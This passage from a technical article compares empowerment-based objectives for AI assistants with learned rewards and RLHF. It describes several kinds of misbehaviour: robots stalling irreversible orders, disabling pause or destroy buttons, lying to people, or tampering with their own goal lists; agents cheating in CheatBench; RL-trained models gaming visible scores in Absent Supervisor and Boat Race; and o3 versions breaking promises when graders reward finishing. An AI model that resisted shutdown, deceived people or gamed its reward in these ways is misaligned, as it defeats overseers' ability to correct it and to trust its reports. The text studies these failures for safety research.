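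If the assistant gives equal weight to everyone's empowerment, having many bystanders can make it nearly useless to its user. With twenty bystanders, it will reduce the user's empowerment by 2 bits to increase each bystander's by 0.11 bits, because the bystanders gain 2.2 bits in total. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which Yang and colleagues consider potentially unrealistic.

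The sum also has the switchboard problem. An assistant could block a bystander's only door, which removes 1 bit of empowerment, and give the bystander two useless switches, which add 2 bits. Measured by joint empowerment, the bystander would be better off.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, had already proposed weights of this kind, called caring coefficients. Their agent adds other agents' expected future rewards to its own, each multiplied by a coefficient. This avoids compensating people with useless switches, but the agent needs some idea of what the others might want. In one version, the agent considers only whoever would be worst off.

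Another version seems better suited to bystanders, whom an assistant has no particular duty to help. The agent loses reward if it leaves others worse off than at the start, but gains nothing by making them better off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might still do harm and then just enough good to make up for it.

In every version, the designers have to set the coefficients before training. Du and colleagues could tune their weight by counting landings, but there is no similar test for the weight on a bystander. A change that helps the bystander may hurt the user, so someone has to decide how much loss to one person is acceptable for a given gain to the other.

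## Scoring the ability to attain goals instead of information

Joint empowerment, like the original measure, scores useless switches as highly as useful doors. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, published in August 2026, Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, propose instead to score how likely people would be to attain each of many possible goals. Their objective is the most developed attempt to fix the empowerment measure without finding out what anyone wants. The robot has a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one, but it forms no belief about which goal a person has.

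### From single goals to one person's power

A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want, such as every state in which they are in the kitchen. The person's goal-attainment capability for goal g in state s is

C(s, g) = 1 if s satisfies g, and otherwise γₕ × E[ C(s′, g) ]

where s′ is the next state and γₕ is a discount factor just below 1. If everything ends without the goal being met, C is zero. A goal that the person would certainly reach in ten steps has a capability of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 if γₕ is 0.99. The average E depends on the robot's own policy and on its model of what the person would do if they wanted g, mistakes included.

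Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms. For example, adding an unreachable goal must change nothing, and the powers a person has in two unconnected situations must add up. Another axiom favours reliable control, which requires the exponent ζ to be greater than 1, and they suggest setting it to 2.

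Suppose a person can choose between two guaranteed outcomes. Two goals have a capability of 1, so the sum is 2 and individual power is 1 bit. Now suppose the person can choose only between two coin tosses, where one gives outcome A or B and the other gives C or D. Each of the four goals has a capability of 1/2, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and individual power is 0 bits. Plain empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because an observer can always tell from the outcome which option the person chose.

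These figures leave out the goal of keeping things as they are. The full proposal requires every state to satisfy at least one goal, which stops individual power from falling below zero.

In the switchboard example, suppose the five possible goals are to be in one of the four rooms or to stay in the hall. With working doors and almost no discounting, individual power is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. With working switches and blocked doors, it is zero, however many switches there are, so the robot unblocks the doors. If the model reflects what people can really do, the keypad and the helicopter add almost nothing to the capability of someone who doesn't know the code or can't fly.

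### From one person to everyone, now and later

The robot combines the individual powers of everyone it affects:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I)

The sum runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours the least powerful. In the earlier example, an assistant that adds up people's bits pushes a box left (4 bits for the user and 1 for the bystander) instead of right (3 and 1.5). With ξ = 1, P is 0.83 for left and 1.06 for right, so a robot that maximises P pushes the box right.

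The formula also protects a person's last binary choice. With ξ = 1, taking someone from 1 bit to 0 adds 1/2 to the sum. Raising another person from 1 bit to any higher level removes less than 1/2, so it can't make up for the loss.

This protection can take a lot of power from the user. If the user has 5 bits and a bystander has none, the robot would cut the user's power to about 3.4 bits to give the bystander a tenth of a bit. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by arguing that everyone has certain minimal rights. Their axioms require ξ to be positive but don't fix its value, so the designers still decide how much power the user should give up.

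Long-term power then combines P over time and over uncertain futures:

L = −log₂ E[ ( Σ γᵣᵘ 2^(−η P) )^ρ ]

Here u counts the steps from now, γᵣ is the robot's discount factor, and E averages over possible futures. A positive η favours steady power, and a positive ρ favours certainty. With one person and all three exponents set to 1, 2 bits on each of two days scores higher than 1 bit on one day and 3 on the other, if discounting is negligible. A certain 2 bits also scores higher than an even chance of 1 or 3.

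Finally, the robot uses soft maximisation, choosing each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β Q), where Q is the long-term power it expects after that action. If β is 5, an action whose Q is 1 bit higher than another's is 32 times as likely.

### Menus, confirmations and commitments

A robot that maximises plain empowerment offers people as many options as it can. Heitzig and Potham's robot offers fewer if it expects people to make mistakes. They model a person as picking the desired option with probability e^b ÷ (e^b + k − 1), where k is the number of options and b measures how reliably the person chooses. The best number of options is then about (e^b − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1), which is 19 for b = 3 and ζ = 2.

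| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Plain empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

The limit is an improvement, but even with the best menu, this person still gets the wrong option nearly half the time. More reliable choosers get longer menus, and with ζ = 2 they also get the wrong option about half the time. A larger exponent gives shorter menus and fewer mistakes. Many people would presumably prefer the five options.

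The robot also has a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants either task A or task B and names the wrong one 10% of the time. The robot acts after k matching instructions in a row and starts again if they conflict. Each instruction takes one step, and γₕ = 0.99.

| Matching instructions needed | Capability for each task | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.667 bits |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.894 bits |
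| 3 | 0.958 | 0.878 bits |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.825 bits |

The best number is two, meaning one order and one confirmation. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, gave three because it did not discount the time that the first round of instructions took. A more patient person faces more questions, and the best number rises to four at γₕ = 0.9999.

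This calculation assumes that the robot's objective counts only the person's present power. If it also counts later power, the robot has a reason to stall, because carrying out an irreversible order removes the person's other options. With the dinner voucher, choosing a meal removes all 3 bits of the owner's power. Postponing dinner by one step multiplies each capability by 0.99, which removes only 0.03 bits. Heitzig and Potham argue that the robot will eventually obey, because a person whose orders never take effect has no capability to attain what they ordered. That rules out permanent refusal but still allows long delays.

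Their robot also makes commitments. Suppose it can do task A or task B and has two buttons. If the buttons have no labels, the person has to guess, so each task has a capability of 1/2 and individual power is log₂ (2 × 1/4) = −1 bit. If the robot ignores the buttons and does A, individual power is 0 bits. If it labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a person who makes no mistakes has 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that, with one perfectly rational person, a robot that fully maximises L does at least as well by committing in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway, which lets the person plan around it.

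A real robot couldn't explain a complicated policy in full. The paper suggests that a robot with only a few buttons could sort the possible goals into groups and assign each button the policy that best serves one group.

### Choosing the list of goals

The formula gives every goal on the list equal weight, so the ability to black out a million homes counts as much as the ability to have tea. The result also depends on how finely the list divides the world. For example, a robot might be able to repair either a door or a screen that shows eight patterns. Going outside is one goal, but the list could count the screen as one goal or eight, so whoever writes the list largely decides which one the robot repairs.

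The robot may influence the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham expect designers to derive the list from a trained model of the world, and the robot's actions affect the observations used to train that model. They warn that faults in this process could produce "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets. If the robot changes the list to raise its score, that is reward tampering.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also write that a robot maximising capability can game the choice of goals. In November 2026 they announced a companion manuscript on this failure and an "architectural repair", but have not yet described the repair.

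In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest their own remedy, which is to treat every possible state as a goal or, where different paths can lead to the same state, every possible continuation of the person's path. Designers then no longer choose the goals, so nobody can add or merge them for convenience.

However, applying this remedy to the switchboard brings back the original problem. Over three steps, there are 585 possible continuations if the switches work, counting those that stop early, and 28 if the doors work. For a person who makes no mistakes, and with almost no discounting, individual power is 9.19 bits with the switches and 4.81 bits with the doors, so the robot blocks the doors again. The objective avoids useless control only if the list of goals leaves out those that nobody cares about, and drawing up such a list requires some knowledge of what people want.

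### Flattering models and useful lies

Individual power also depends on the robot's model of human behaviour. Suppose the person choosing from the menu has b = 3, but the robot believes b = 5. The robot would then calculate that the best menu has 147 options and gives the person 5.22 bits. With that menu, the person would actually find the right option only 12% of the time and have 1.10 bits, less than half of what the 19-option menu gives.

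A robot can raise b legitimately, for instance by teaching people to make better decisions. But if its behaviour influences how it estimates b, it can also raise its score by making people look more capable than they are. Heitzig and Potham call this error "wishful thinking" and consider the model of human behaviour especially vulnerable to it.

That model is meant to create good incentives as well as to be accurate. In the 2025 version, the simulated person expects the robot to take the worst action that its commitments allow. According to the paper, this assumption is meant to encourage commitments, not to be realistic. The 2026 theorem on commitments needs a less pessimistic assumption, that the person considers possible every action the robot has not ruled out. Still, a model adjusted to produce good incentives may give a poor estimate of what people can do.

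A robot with an accurate model can still be rewarded for deceiving people. Heitzig and Potham note that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would leave them less able to attain their goals. For example, two neighbours might share a well that runs dry if both take too much, and each might take less if they thought the other was watching. A robot could then raise both neighbours' capabilities by falsely telling each that the other is watching. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot predicts. Designers would have to decide how much weight to give that penalty.

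The objective removes the incentive for brainwashing that worried Byrnes. Individual power covers every goal on the list, whichever one the person has, so the robot gains nothing directly by changing what someone wants, though it isn't penalised for doing so either.

### Pause and destroy buttons

Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A working pause button gives the person an extra choice, which is worth 1 bit, but the person loses the bits that the robot's help adds while it is paused. Destruction makes this loss permanent. They conclude that the robot will usually leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button. In their simulation, the person has 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot then allows pausing if the chance that the person pauses it at any step is below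 about 1 in 11.

The proof does not use the objective that the paper defines, however. It gives a person with I bits a score of −I^(−ξη), but the formulas for P and L imply −2^(−ξηI). The difference is large. With the second expression and ξη = 1, the extra bit from the pause button halves the penalty at each step, while being paused multiplies it by 2^d. If p is the chance of a pause at each step, the robot leaves the button working only if

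p < 1 ÷ [ γᵣ × (2^d − 1) ]

With γᵣ = 0.99, a robot whose help is worth 1 bit always allows pausing. If its help is worth 2 bits, it allows pausing only when the chance of a pause is at most 34% per step. This limit falls to 3% at 5 bits and to 0.1% at 10 bits, the value used in the simulation. By contrast, the robot disables the destroy button once the chance of its use exceeds about 0.2% per step, even if the robot's help is worth only 1 bit and the chance of a pause is 5%.

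So the more useful a robot estimates itself to be, the stronger its reason to disable both buttons. It also calculates d from its own model, and people are most likely to need an off switch when that model is wrong. If the model overestimates the robot's usefulness, the robot has a reason to disable the switch. A person would be no more able to stop this robot than one that maximises its own empowerment, even though this robot would be resisting for the person's sake.

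Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could make the robot assume that, at every step, it has a small chance of breaking down or starting to minimise human power. The robot would then have a reason not to let people become too dependent on it. It might also value a working destroy button more, although Heitzig and Potham did not analyse that case. The designers would have to choose the probability.

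### What soft maximisation can prevent

Heitzig and Potham give two reasons for maximising only softly. The robot's model may be wrong, and the formula will "almost certainly" miss some important aspects of power, which full maximisation could drive to very undesirable levels. This is the usual worry about proxies, applied to their own objective.

Soft maximisation helps when errors are small compared with 1/β bits, but larger errors can still strongly affect the robot's choices. In the menu example, the robot that overestimates the person believes that 147 options are worth 1.31 bits more than 19. If β is 5 and only the menu matters, the robot is about 90 times as likely to offer the 147 options as the 19. A smaller β would make this mistake less likely, but it would also make the robot choose bad actions more often when its model is right.

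Heitzig has also tried stating the aim in words, instructing a bot running on the language model Claude Opus 4.6 "to increase (not to maximize!)" human empowerment. The bot still frequently told people that it was trying to maximise empowerment. This informal trial only tested what a chatbot writes, so it is weak evidence about the mathematical policy. But Heitzig doubts that any system with a learned decision-making component can be made verifiably safe, and would prefer to write that component by hand. The handwritten component would first discard actions that carry more than a small risk of reducing people's combined power, then choose softly among the rest using other scores, such as honesty and helpfulness.

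Used this way, power is a constraint instead of the objective. Once an action passes the test, a higher power estimate gives it no further advantage, so the system has less incentive to select actions whose power it overestimates. An error can still let a harmful action through. The 2026 paper also mentions such constraints and notes that in some situations no action may satisfy them.

### One experiment

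The 2025 paper tested the objective in a small grid with one robot and one person. A locked door separated the person from part of the grid, and only the robot could fetch the key. Every open cell was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to pick up the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

This shows that a robot can learn helpful behaviour from the objective, but not that the new objective is better than plain human empowerment, which also rewards opening doors. The grid had no useless switches to divert the robot, and no menus, confirmations or off switches. It also had only one person, so it could not test the formula for sharing power. The 2026 paper leaves further testing to later work.

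In larger environments where people can return to earlier states, the 2025 equations for human behaviour can have several solutions, because a person who expects to choose well later has more to gain from choosing well now. In an example with two actions, the person takes the better one about 52%, 59% or 72% of the time, depending on the solution. A robot that adopted the 72% solution without evidence would again overestimate the person. The 2026 paper avoids multiple solutions by assuming that no state ever recurs.

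Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to attack the whole approach, including the training of the world model and the choice of goals. They also suggest a compromise in which the robot gives more weight to goals it believes the person actually has.

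## How explicit reward learning compares

Heitzig and Potham's objective ignores useless control only if someone supplies a list of goals that people might care about. In reward learning, the assistant instead learns what people care about by asking them to judge outcomes or by watching what they do. It could learn, for example, that the person in the wheelchair likes the small room. But training the assistant to maximise the output of a model of people's preferences also rewards it for exploiting the model's mistakes.

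### Learning a reward from comparisons

Companies train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A network called the reward model then learns to give each answer a score r that predicts those choices, usually with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 88%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot's policy π to raise

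E[ r(answer) ] − β × D(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the policy before this stage of training, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from π₀. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that the policy keeps producing new answers during training, so the reward model has to score answers that may differ from the ones people compared.

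Comparisons leave the reward ambiguous. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as whether 5 points have been added to every answer's reward, which doesn't change the predicted choices. The ambiguity is more serious when people can't see everything that matters to them. If they compare photographs of rooms, "the room is clean" and "the room looks clean in the photograph" predict the same choices, and more photographs from the same angle won't distinguish them. The robot that put itself between the camera and the object it was meant to grasp exploited this kind of ambiguity.

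The reward model can also give accurate scores to every answer in its training data but inaccurate scores to the answers that the optimised policy gives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes this as a distribution shift, which arises because the reward model helps to select the policy's answers.

### Learning a reward from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, designers record a person's actions, assume the person is more likely to take better actions, and search for a reward function that makes the recorded actions probable. They then train the robot on that reward function.

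Suppose a person picks tea on nine mornings in ten and coffee on the tenth. A common model makes the probability of each choice proportional to e^(b × r), where r is the reward for the drink and b measures how reliably the person picks the better one. The data then fix only the product

b × [r(tea) − r(coffee)] = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

Tea may be worth 2.2 points more than coffee to someone with b = 1, or 1 point more to someone with b = 2.2. The equation also holds if b = −1 and coffee is worth 2.2 points more, which describes a person who usually picks the drink they like less. We can rule that out by common sense, but not by observing more mornings of the same kind. Designers therefore have to assume something about how people make mistakes before they can infer preferences from behaviour.

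Two reward functions can explain the same behaviour but imply different ways to help. Someone who walks to the kitchen every evening may want the food or the view from the window. A robot that brings them dinner in the bedroom helps only if they want the food. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, calls this ambiguity a basic weakness of inverse reinforcement learning.

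### When more optimisation makes the result worse

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as a policy optimises a learned reward harder, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, had it label comparisons, and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. If d is the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, the gold score approximately followed

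- d × (α − κd) when they generated n answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest
- d × (α − κ ln d) when they used reinforcement learning

where α and κ depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and κ = 0.2 in the first formula, the gold score rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. Beyond that it falls, and at d = 5 it is back where it started. The gold model was itself only a stand-in for people, so the curves measure disagreement between two models.

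According to Wang and colleagues, later work found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model and in methods that only select among finished answers. Quality can start to fall before training has completed one pass through the data.

The curves suggest tracking real performance and stopping when it falls. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (October 2026) described a failure that this simple precaution misses. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using reward models that score camera images against a written instruction. Before this training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in another 14.1%. The table gives the change in percentage points.

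| Reward used in training | Success | Failure with the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a learned reward model | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own check of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training appeared to go well, judging by the success rate under Robometer. When Luo and colleagues ran the trained policies on a real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's check. The untrained policy's rate was 8.3%.

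Robometer also passes the usual accuracy test. Given a random success and a random failure, it scores the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure is opening the wrong drawer, that figure drops to 54%. The overall figure hides this weakness because most failures are clumsy attempts that open nothing, which are easy to score correctly.

Both outcomes rise because the best policy under a divergence penalty multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the outcome's score and β is the weight of the penalty. The results are then rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the outcomes start at 17% (right drawer), 14% (wrong drawer) and 69% (nothing useful), with scores of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, the new shares are 36%, 27% and 36%. The wrong drawer's share nearly doubles even though the right drawer scores higher, because both score well above the failures, whose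 share falls. With β = 0.01, the right drawer's share is more than 99%. But if the reward model had scored the wrong drawer 0.8 and the right one 0.75, the wrong drawer's share would be more than 99%.

Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict, before training, which of three arrangements in a cube-stacking task would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. They also found that they could repair the reward by re-rendering each video with the objects the instruction didn't name back in their original places, so that moving the wrong drawer earned no reward. Training on the scores from the re-rendered videos raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

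### What reward models get wrong

Reward models for text also have blind spots. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of answers. Each pair contains a sound answer and a similar "hacked" one with a particular fault, such as fake authority, a missing reasoning step or flattery. For 784 of the pairs, two New York attorneys wrote or revised questions and good answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then inserted the faults, and three law students checked the results under the attorneys' supervision. The other 419 pairs came from an existing general benchmark. In the legal set, the hacked answers were on average within about 1% of the length of the sound ones, so a reward model would gain nothing by scoring longer answers higher.

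Eight open reward models preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, where chance would give 50%. Their accuracy was far lower in some categories. When the hacked answer left out caveats that a careful lawyer would include, GRM-Llama-3.2 preferred the careful answer in only 21% of pairs, so training a chatbot on its scores would strongly reward sounding certain. Size didn't solve the problem, since the largest model, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 79.9%, and a model with 8 billion scored highest.

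Fine-tuning the reward models on examples of the faults raised their scores in the weakest categories by about 7 points on average. Liu and colleagues gained 21 points with a different repair. These reward models compute the final score as a weighted sum of internal features, and the researchers removed from the weights the directions in which hacked answers differed from sound ones. However, this edit needs examples of each fault, and it made the largest model slightly worse on the general categories, which it did not target. RewardHackBench also tests reward models on fixed answers, whereas a policy in training can discover faults missing from the benchmark.

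### Exploiting hand-written rewards

Many recent reports of reward hacking involve rewards that weren't learned from people, such as unit tests or points in a game. These reports are evidence about proxies in general, but they can't show that learning a reward from people causes reward hacking.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted nine small grid games from 2017 into text. In some of them, the agent sees one score while a hidden score tracks what the designers want. In Absent Supervisor, for example, taking a shortcut lowers the visible score only when a supervisor is watching, but it counts as a violation in the hidden score either way. Without training on the game, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points on the visible score and 13.4 on the hidden one.

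Çağatan and Zhao then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible score. Before training, the models did badly on both scores, with no such gap between them. After training on Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 visible points and 25 hidden ones, although the researchers had to stop that run early. In Boat Race, where the agent should complete laps, the models learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which earned about 22 visible points and almost no hidden ones. Finer-grained credit for each step, a longer memory, bonuses for randomness and prompts to explore did not fix the failures they were tested on.

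Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, because the models never discovered the laps. But their figures suggest that exploring would not have been enough. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an untrained model that did complete laps, earned 24.1 visible points, barely more than the 22 from stepping back and forth. A model that found both behaviours would therefore have gained little visible score by choosing the laps.

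*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier agents in September 2026 on hard assignments, each with a planted way to cheat. In one, the agent had to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata pointed to a file with the coordinates. Trying to read the file counted as cheating. Averaged over ten categories, the cheating score was 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, about 47% for GPT-6 Astra and 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Reminders to work honestly often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it. The software around the model also affected how often agents cheated. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with its maker's software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative.

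These figures measure how often agents take a planted opportunity, not which part of their training taught them to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to identifying the cause. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents that described the grader as rewarding task completion, and another copy on documents that described it as rewarding honesty. They then put the copies in a situation where finishing a coding task meant breaking a promise.

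| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. A model like this can look honest as long as it expects honesty to score well. The result concerns graders of any kind, so an agent trained on an empowerment estimate might also learn to base its behaviour on what it believes about the estimator, though Højmark and colleagues did not test that.

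### Making the exploit readable

Designers may not notice an exploit if the agent's learned strategy is stored in a network's weights. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, stored the strategy in written instructions instead. One language model performs a task, while another reads the transcripts and scores, rewrites the first model's instructions, and keeps the versions that score higher.

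They tried this with three deliberately flawed rewards. The first, a hand-written answer key for a multiple-choice test, rewarded the wrong answer whenever the question hinted at it. The second rewarded agreement with delusional ideas, but only when the user trusted AI. The third was a language model's grade for chains of words. Commentary in the answer could affect the grade, so an answer scored higher if it left out the self-criticism the user had asked for.

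Instructions that led to frequent cheating usually described the trick openly. Models that learned the same tricks through reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently in their written reasoning. Deleting the offending instructions reduced cheating and raised the true score, but somewhat lowered the flawed one. In most runs, though, Biddulph and Carroll had told the rewriting model to look for exploits, and they identified the exploit for the model that removed it from the instructions. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions fully matched reinforcement learning's score.

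The same technique could in principle optimise instructions for an empowerment score. It might produce a line such as "keep the user's options open by delaying the order". A person could recognise and delete that line, but only by knowing what the user wants, which the empowerment score leaves out.

### Staying uncertain about the reward

So far the agent has treated its learned reward as correct. In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues formalised in 2016, the agent and the person share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The agent starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as the person acts. Its objective is to maximise the unknown function, so it can gain by asking a question or letting the person stop it.

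Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the person with probability p and −10 otherwise. Doing nothing is worth 0. The robot can act at once, or propose the action and let the person veto it. If the person judges wrongly with probability e, the two options are worth

- acting at once: 10 × (2p − 1)
- proposing first: 10 × (p − e)

For p = 0.6 and a person who never errs, acting is worth 2 and proposing is worth 6. As long as p is at least one half, proposing is better exactly when e < 1 − p, meaning the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, even without a special rule about off switches.

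That reason weakens as the robot learns. At p = 0.95, it should ask only if the person errs less than 5% of the time. If the person errs 10% of the time, the robot acts without asking, which is correct if its 95% estimate is well founded. But if the estimate comes from a faulty model of how people behave, the robot will override a person who is right. Uncertainty also doesn't help if the robot has ruled out the correct reward function from the start. If no reward function on its list values the small room, no amount of wheelchair driving will teach it that the person likes being there. Singha notes that assistance games need strong assumptions about human rationality.

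Singha proposes a simpler use of uncertainty, reducing the reward wherever several value estimates disagree or human ratings vary. In small grids this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%, though the human ratings were simulated, using three annotators. The method assumes that errors in the reward are larger where uncertainty is larger. That assumption fails when everyone makes the same mistake. If three raters all overrate legal advice that lacks caveats, their ratings agree and the method doesn't reduce the reward.

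### Does strong optimisation end in catastrophe?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent will produce disaster under almost any fixed reward for outcomes, whether the reward is hand-written or learned. They use "consequentialist" for rewards that depend on what happens and not on how the agent brings it about.

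Marklund and colleagues compare two agents that don't know what their designers want. The first also knows nothing about the world and acts at random, so it is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over. The second knows the world perfectly and maximises a reward unrelated to the designers' wishes. It is much worse, because it will rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary score. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between what these two agents achieve.

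Their main theorem gives the minimum information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

V is the safety threshold, and v is slightly above the average value of maximising an unrelated reward. D measures how different two biased coins are if they land heads with probabilities V and v. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The factor 1/p is there because designers don't know which outcomes will be possible. They have to provide a ranked list of good ones, long enough that the agent will find one it can reach before it comes to a bad one.

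With V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is 2.33 bits. If even the most attainable outcome is possible only one time in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.33 billion bits. A yes-or-no comparison supplies at most one bit, so people would need to make more than two billion comparisons. Text that people have written could supply some of this information instead.

This figure depends on p, which depends on how finely one divides up the outcomes. Marklund and colleagues' example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, where an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. Any particular record is almost impossible to bring about. But designers don't care about most of the details, and if they can group together all the records in which "the grid keeps running much as it does now", an agent could bring about one of them nearly every time. With p = 0.9, the bound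 falls to 2.6 bits.

Marklund and colleagues consider such groups in another theorem and argue that p would stay small, assuming that when one outcome in a group is attainable, all the others are too. That seems wrong for a broad group, since nobody can choose exactly which requests customers will send. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes, or groups of outcomes, are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about a blackout in another group. Reward models are useful because they generalise across such cases, though imperfectly, as RewardHackBench and the drawer experiments show. The theorem identifies conditions under which strong optimisation is disastrous, but it doesn't establish that real reward models meet them.

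Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, for any positive amount of information about the true reward, there is a proxy and a limited strength of optimisation that together beat the harmless random agent. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that strength. They also suggest, as another remedy, updating the reward as the agent acts, which drops their assumption that designers fix it beforehand.

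### Whether the theorem covers empowerment

Marklund and colleagues do not mention empowerment in their proofs, so applying the proofs to it is an inference. They assume that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. But a room's empowerment score depends on whether its door is locked, which is a fact about the environment. The theorem therefore does not seem to cover an agent that calculates empowerment from what it learns about the world.

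One could bring it back in by adding everything that affects empowerment, including the lock, to the description of each outcome. The rule that turns descriptions into scores is then fixed in advance and contains almost no information about what these particular designers want, so the theorem would predict catastrophe. But that prediction relies on the assumption that values are independent across outcomes, which means that outcomes with more options are no more likely to be good than others. Supporters of empowerment reject this assumption because they think options help with nearly every goal, so the theorem can't settle the dispute.

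The informal worry still applies, because options and value may go together in most situations people have seen but diverge in ones that a powerful agent can create, as they did on the switchboard. A measure of the person's empowerment computed under the assistant's own policy also depends on what the person could have done, not only on outcomes. The theorem therefore applies to it even less, but that doesn't make it safer to maximise.

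### The two approaches side by side

The table compares an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment with one that maximises a reward learned from people. The last column gives the kind of evidence for each comparison.

| Question | Human empowerment | Learned reward | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must designers specify? | Whose empowerment, over which outcomes and what horizon | Whose judgements, on which examples, and how people make mistakes | Direct, from the methods themselves |
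| What does the system learn? | How the world responds to the person's actions | Which outcomes people favour | Direct |
| What can training exploit? | Useless options, preserved options and errors in the estimator | Errors in the reward model and in people's judgements | Direct for both, though mostly from small simulations for empowerment |
| How does a failure show? | The person has a high score but gets less done | Bad work gets a high score, sometimes while success also rises | Direct |
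| Does more human data correct it? | Only if designers add goals or preferences | Partly, if people can recognise the error | Direct for learned rewards, inference for empowerment |
| What does extreme optimisation lead to? | Useless options without limit, or commitments that never happen | Whatever the reward model overrates most | Exact toy examples, otherwise inference |

More human data wouldn't correct an agent that maximises its own empowerment, because its objective doesn't include what people want.

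The difference in the fifth row matters most for repairs. When Luo and colleagues found that their robot opened the wrong drawer, they could change what they showed the reward model. But if an empowerment score is higher for switches than for doors, computing it more accurately won't change that. People can correct a learned reward only after they notice an error, though, and raters who can't judge the work will add more of the same mistakes.

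Experiments have compared empowerment directly with goal inference, not with RLHF, and only in small games. Empowerment did better in Du and colleagues' grid when the list of candidate goals omitted the right one, and it disempowered bystanders less often in two of Yang and colleagues' four conditions. We can therefore only infer how empowerment and explicit reward learning would compare in a highly capable assistant.

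### Adding empowerment to a learned reward

The simplest hybrid multiplies human empowerment by a weight c and adds it to the learned reward, much as Du and colleagues added empowerment to their copilot's reward for landing. The empowerment term can correct some mistakes in the learned reward. Suppose an assistant is tidying a desk. Throwing away old papers has a learned reward of 0.9 and leaves the owner with 1 bit of control over them. Filing them has a learned reward of 0.8 and leaves 3 bits. The owner would prefer filing, and the assistant chooses it if c is above 0.05.

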